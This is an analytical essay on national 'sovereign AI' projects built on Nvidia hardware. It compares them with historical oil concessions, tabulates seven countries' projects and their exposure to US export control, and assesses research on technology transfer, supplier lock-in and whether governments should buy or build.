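Few of the governments that buy from Nvidia will train a frontier model, but Nvidia also promises them control over the AI they use. They gain a good deal of control over their data and any model they have trained or downloaded, but little over future chip deliveries, which the US government can stop.

### The comparison with oil concessions

An oil concession gave a foreign company exclusive rights to the oil under a territory, usually in return for royalties. In January 2026 Yew and colleagues, three AI researchers and a historian, compared these agreements with the sovereign-AI offers of Nvidia and other American companies. They worry that the sellers now get to define sovereignty, and will choose meanings they can sell. To separate those meanings, they borrow four senses of the word from the political scientist Stephen Krasner:

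| Sense | What the state can do | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Regulate what crosses its borders | Keeping citizens' data in the country |
| Domestic | Exercise effective control at home | Authority over data centres and those who run them |
| Westphalian | Keep outsiders out of its decisions | A model whose account of national history no foreign company sets |
| International legal | Win recognition from other states | Joint projects and alliances of small states |

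A purchase can improve one kind of sovereignty and leave another unchanged. Deutsche Telekom's Munich cloud keeps data in Germany under a German operator, which helps interdependence and domestic sovereignty. It does little for Westphalian sovereignty, because a foreign government can still decide whether the site gets new chips.

Nvidia's language resembles that of Aramco, the American company that then pumped Saudi Arabia's oil. Aramco called its business the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to present it as a force for modernisation. It needed the king's support as much as he wanted its technology. Yew and colleagues found the same themes of partnership and national leadership in Nvidia's blog posts. This is weak evidence that the terms of the deals are similar, since nearly every company calls its customers partners.

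The parallel with oil is stronger for expertise. Oil-producing countries still depended on foreign engineers after they nationalised the industry, because their own workers had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machines. British oil companies had trained workers to be more productive, not to become experts who could run the industry. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. If they learn mainly to use its tools, India could end up similarly dependent on foreign engineers.

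Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies bought a resource from the host country, while AI companies sell one, and a data centre can go almost anywhere. But they argue that a seller can also take things, such as data and cheap labour. Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for Telugu, an Indian language. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) describe Iceland's partnership with OpenAI as a trade of language data for access.

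The buying countries also have less to gain from nationalisation, which eventually gave oil states control. Saudi Arabia completed its takeover of Aramco in 1980, and the oilfields are still producing. A government that seized a GPU cluster would achieve very little, because the machines lose most of their value within a few years.

One of Yew and colleagues' two proposals is to measure technology transfer. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on the Saudis they train, the research they do in the kingdom and the salaries they pay to Saudis. A government could score AI vendors in a similar way, giving more credit for skills that work with any supplier's products. It could also check whether local staff can change a model without the vendor's software. Nvidia's NeMo software is open source, but Yew and colleagues say that using it in production requires a licence priced by the GPU.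 At the list price of $4,500 per GPU, licences for a site with 10,000 GPUs would cost $45 million a year.

The other proposal is to trace data to its final use, so that a country can tell whether its people benefit from the data and electricity they supply. It draws on a 1962 United Nations resolution on sovereignty over natural resources. A contract can easily specify who may keep and reuse citizens' prompts, but it is much harder to trace a document after a developer has mixed it into trillions of tokens. Yew and colleagues don't offer a method for doing so.

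### Nvidia's part in spreading the term

Yew and colleagues rely partly on *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* (2025), in which Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst examined all 485 articles in the news database Nexis Uni that contained the phrase "sovereign AI" by 19 April 2025. The earliest appeared on WalesOnline in February 2023, and the phrase then spread to India, South Korea, Germany and elsewhere. Jang found that Nvidia was among the phrase's earliest and main promoters, and that the coverage seldom mentioned dependence on American chips, software and licences.

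The two-page paper gives no counts for either finding, so both depend on Jang's reading of the articles, but the timing fits. Meinhardt and colleagues date Huang's call for every country to build sovereign AI to November 2023, nine months after the WalesOnline article, and say the idea spread worldwide after his Dubai talk. So Nvidia did a great deal to popularise the phrase but didn't coin it.

Critics use the term "sovereignty-washing" for selling dependence as independence. France's digital minister used it in 2025 about American cloud companies' partnerships in Europe. In a commentary for Fortune (2025), the investor Nathan Benaich wrote, "The harder nations push for AI independence, the deeper their dependencies become." Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the offers of Nvidia, OpenAI and three cloud companies and found that the products increase local control over data and computing but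 also make the buyer more reliant on the vendor.

### Seven projects compared

How well the criticism fits depends on the project:

| Project | Site owner or provider | Operator | Chips | Main software | Base weights | Who can block new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Eclairion | Mistral | Nvidia | Mistral's, on Nvidia's | Mistral's own | United States |
| Telekom, Germany | Telekom, with Polarise | Telekom | Nvidia | Nvidia's | SOOFI's own, in training | United States |
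| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia | OpenAI's, on Nvidia's | OpenAI's, closed | United States (waiver for G42 ends in April 2027) |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Nvidia, AMD | Nvidia's, AMD's | ALLaM: some versions from Llama, one from scratch | United States (licence needed) |
| Sarvam, India | Yotta | Yotta | Nvidia | Nvidia's NeMo | Sarvam's own | United States |
| A.X K1, South Korea | SK Telecom | SK Telecom | Nvidia | SK Telecom's, on Nvidia's | SK Telecom's own | United States |
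| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia | Indosat | Indosat | Nvidia | Nvidia's | Llama and Gemma, through SEA-LION | United States (licence needed) |

The charge of sovereignty-washing fits Stargate UAE best, because the Emirates provide the site but neither run the machines nor hold the model weights. Even the Abu Dhabi government's AI cloud, with more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, runs in an Oracle cloud region. The charge is weakest against Sarvam and SK Telecom. SK Telecom bought its own GPUs, up to 1,536 H200s, and pretrained A.X K1 on them in about 73 days.

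The base weights vary most, and they depend more on what the local team decided to build than on what Nvidia sold it. The last column hardly varies. Nearly all the chips also pass through Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could stop supply even if Washington wanted it to continue.

### What the buyer keeps if relations break down

| Point of pressure | Who could use it | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|
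| New chips | Washington or Nvidia | Installed GPUs, which keep working but age |
| Spare parts | Washington or Nvidia | A cluster that shrinks as parts fail |
| Software updates | Nvidia, or Washington by order | The installed versions, without new security fixes |
| Cloud access and hosted models | The cloud company or model developer | Any data and models stored elsewhere |
| Legal orders for data | American authorities, if an American company holds the data | Data held by a domestic operator, or encrypted with keys the vendor lacks |

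Spare parts would matter sooner than new chips, though they get less attention. Lu and colleagues cite a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s, which unexpected failures interrupted 419 times in 54 days. More than half of the failures came from the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have at least two such faults a day. Many need only a restart, and a chatbot can keep running on the remaining servers. Large training runs would suffer more because one fault can stop the whole job.

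Cloud access can end much faster. Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its services in 2025. A supplier can also withdraw before a project opens, as OpenAI did when it shelved its planned Stargate site in the United Kingdom.

Data stored in the buying country can still be subject to American legal orders if an American company runs the servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Two French ventures, S3NS and Bleu, reduce this risk by running their own clouds on technology from Google and Microsoft, respectively. The Emirates' exposure may be growing. If G42 becomes a "U.S. company" to keep its access to chips, American authorities could presumably demand data that it holds in Abu Dhabi.

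### What the 92% figure counts

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that Nvidia powers 92% of sovereign AI models. The figure comes from the market-research firm Counterpoint Research, whose *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) assessed more than 80 countries. The firm's research director announced the figure on 5 August (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*).

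Counterpoint counted more than 170 models from 55 countries, excluding the United States and China. According to 박 (2026), a Korean journalist, developers trained or ran 92.4% of them on Nvidia's chips, 4.1% on AMD's and 1.7% on Cerebras's.

The figure is a share of models, not of chips, computing power or money. A lightly adapted version of Llama counts as much as a model trained from scratch on thousands of GPUs. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026) instead presented AMD's 4% as a share of sovereign AI infrastructure.

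Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects counted in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The true share is probably higher, because some projects have not disclosed their chips.

Benzinga quotes Einstein as saying that "hosting is increasingly Sovereign while the AI chip source is not". He attributes Nvidia's position partly to CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. A team that switches to AMD has to rewrite and retune much of its code. Each optimisation for Nvidia, such as those behind Sarvam's voice agents, adds to that work.

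### Why partial control can be worth having

Nvidia's defenders can point out that a supplier cannot recall downloaded weights, so a government with a good open model and working machines can keep a service running through a long dispute. The Swiss canton of Ticino built a translator on the national model, Apertus, that handles confidential documents without sending them abroad. The tool translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

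Running the systems locally also builds skills. SK Telecom's staff prepared about 10 trillion tokens of text and ran a large training job for more than two months, and much of what they learned would apply to any supplier's chips. A country that only hosts OpenAI's servers learns far less. The oil comparison is therefore a better reason to think carefully about what to teach than to avoid buying.

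Full independence is also out of reach for almost every country. CNAS notes that even the United States relies on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, and Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations. CNAS has an interest in making this argument because it wants America to be other countries' preferred supplier, but the structure of the supply chain supports its claim.

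Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, with this index:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

The terms stand for a country's capacity in data, computing, models and local norms. Each is between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Computing capacity rises with spending:

$$C = 1 - e^{-a x}$$

Here *x* is the money spent and *a* is how effectively the country turns it into capacity. The formula does not depend on where the chips come from, so a government could raise its score just by buying more from Nvidia. Elsewhere in their model, Singh and Sengupta subtract a penalty for foreign exposure, but it depends on general openness, not on reliance on a single supplier. A better index would lower *C* when one foreign government can block replacements.

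Singh and Sengupta also warn that control can erode after launch. If a ministry relies on a foreign company for each update, its model may gradually change in ways nobody there chose. The ministry needs staff who can test and reject updates.

### Whether to buy or build

Lu and colleagues' framework of February 2026 helps governments decide how much of this control to pay for. It covers these main routes, from least control to most:

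| Route | What the government gets |
|---|---|
| Buy access by the token | Quick deployment, but prompts go to the provider |
| Buy a private copy or dedicated service | A stable version, often inside an approved cloud |
| Combine a bought model with local data or hosting | A strong model, with sensitive records under local control |
| Adapt an open model | Full control of the adapted weights |
| Train from scratch | Control over the training data and every later choice |

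They ask governments to compare the routes on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available resources, national fit and how fast technology is changing. They conclude that there is "no single right answer" and expect most countries to combine several routes, buying for routine work and keeping more control over sensitive uses. Whatever the route, they recommend diversifying suppliers of chips, software, expertise and energy, and deciding in advance what would make a government reconsider, such as a price rise or a much better open model.

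The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to decide, because it sets no weights or thresholds and a ministry could use it to justify almost any choice. The practical advice is firmer. Although several of its authors helped build Apertus or SEA-LION, they advise teams with limited money or expertise to adapt an open model.

Lu and colleagues report that the Swiss team used about 6 million GPU-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus from scratch, while Singapore's team used about 76,000, roughly one-eightieth as many, to adapt a Llama model of the same size. They still favour small early investments in tests and training experiments, because a country that waits for years may find it hard to catch up on skills. But both teams used Nvidia GPUs, so both countries still depended on Nvidia for chips after building their models.

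### AMD, Huawei and shared machines

AMD is the most practical alternative to Nvidia for now. Motif, whose model had the best benchmark score in South Korea's contest in August, has built models on AMD chips, and Upstage has adopted them too. A government that keeps its software working on both Nvidia and AMD chips can bargain over price, as Humain can, and survive a shortage at one supplier. But AMD and Cerebras are also American, so buying from them doesn't protect a government from decisions made in Washington.

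Buying Huawei chips would remove Washington's direct control over a country's supply but give Beijing a similar power. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach American export rules. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, and analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take over most of that market, so they may have little left to export. A country that wants a Chinese alternative can more easily download Qwen and run it on the Nvidia machines it already has.

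A domestic chip industry will take longer to build. Meinhardt and colleagues mention SiPearl, which designs chips in France, and Rapidus, which manufactures them in Japan, but most countries will buy foreign AI chips for years.

Shared regional capacity costs less per country and keeps expensive machines busier. Finland hosts LUMI, an AMD-based supercomputer that a group of European countries shares. The University of Cape Town is starting much smaller, with a grant of about $4.2 million, enough to buy 70 GB300s at the price Mistral paid. It hopes to serve about 300 researchers at five or more African institutions by the third year. Countries that share a machine still depend on the same chipmakers, and they have to agree on who gets to use it in a crisis. But for a country that needs a few dozen GPUs for research, a guaranteed share of a neighbour's machine is probably more useful than a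 national AI factory.
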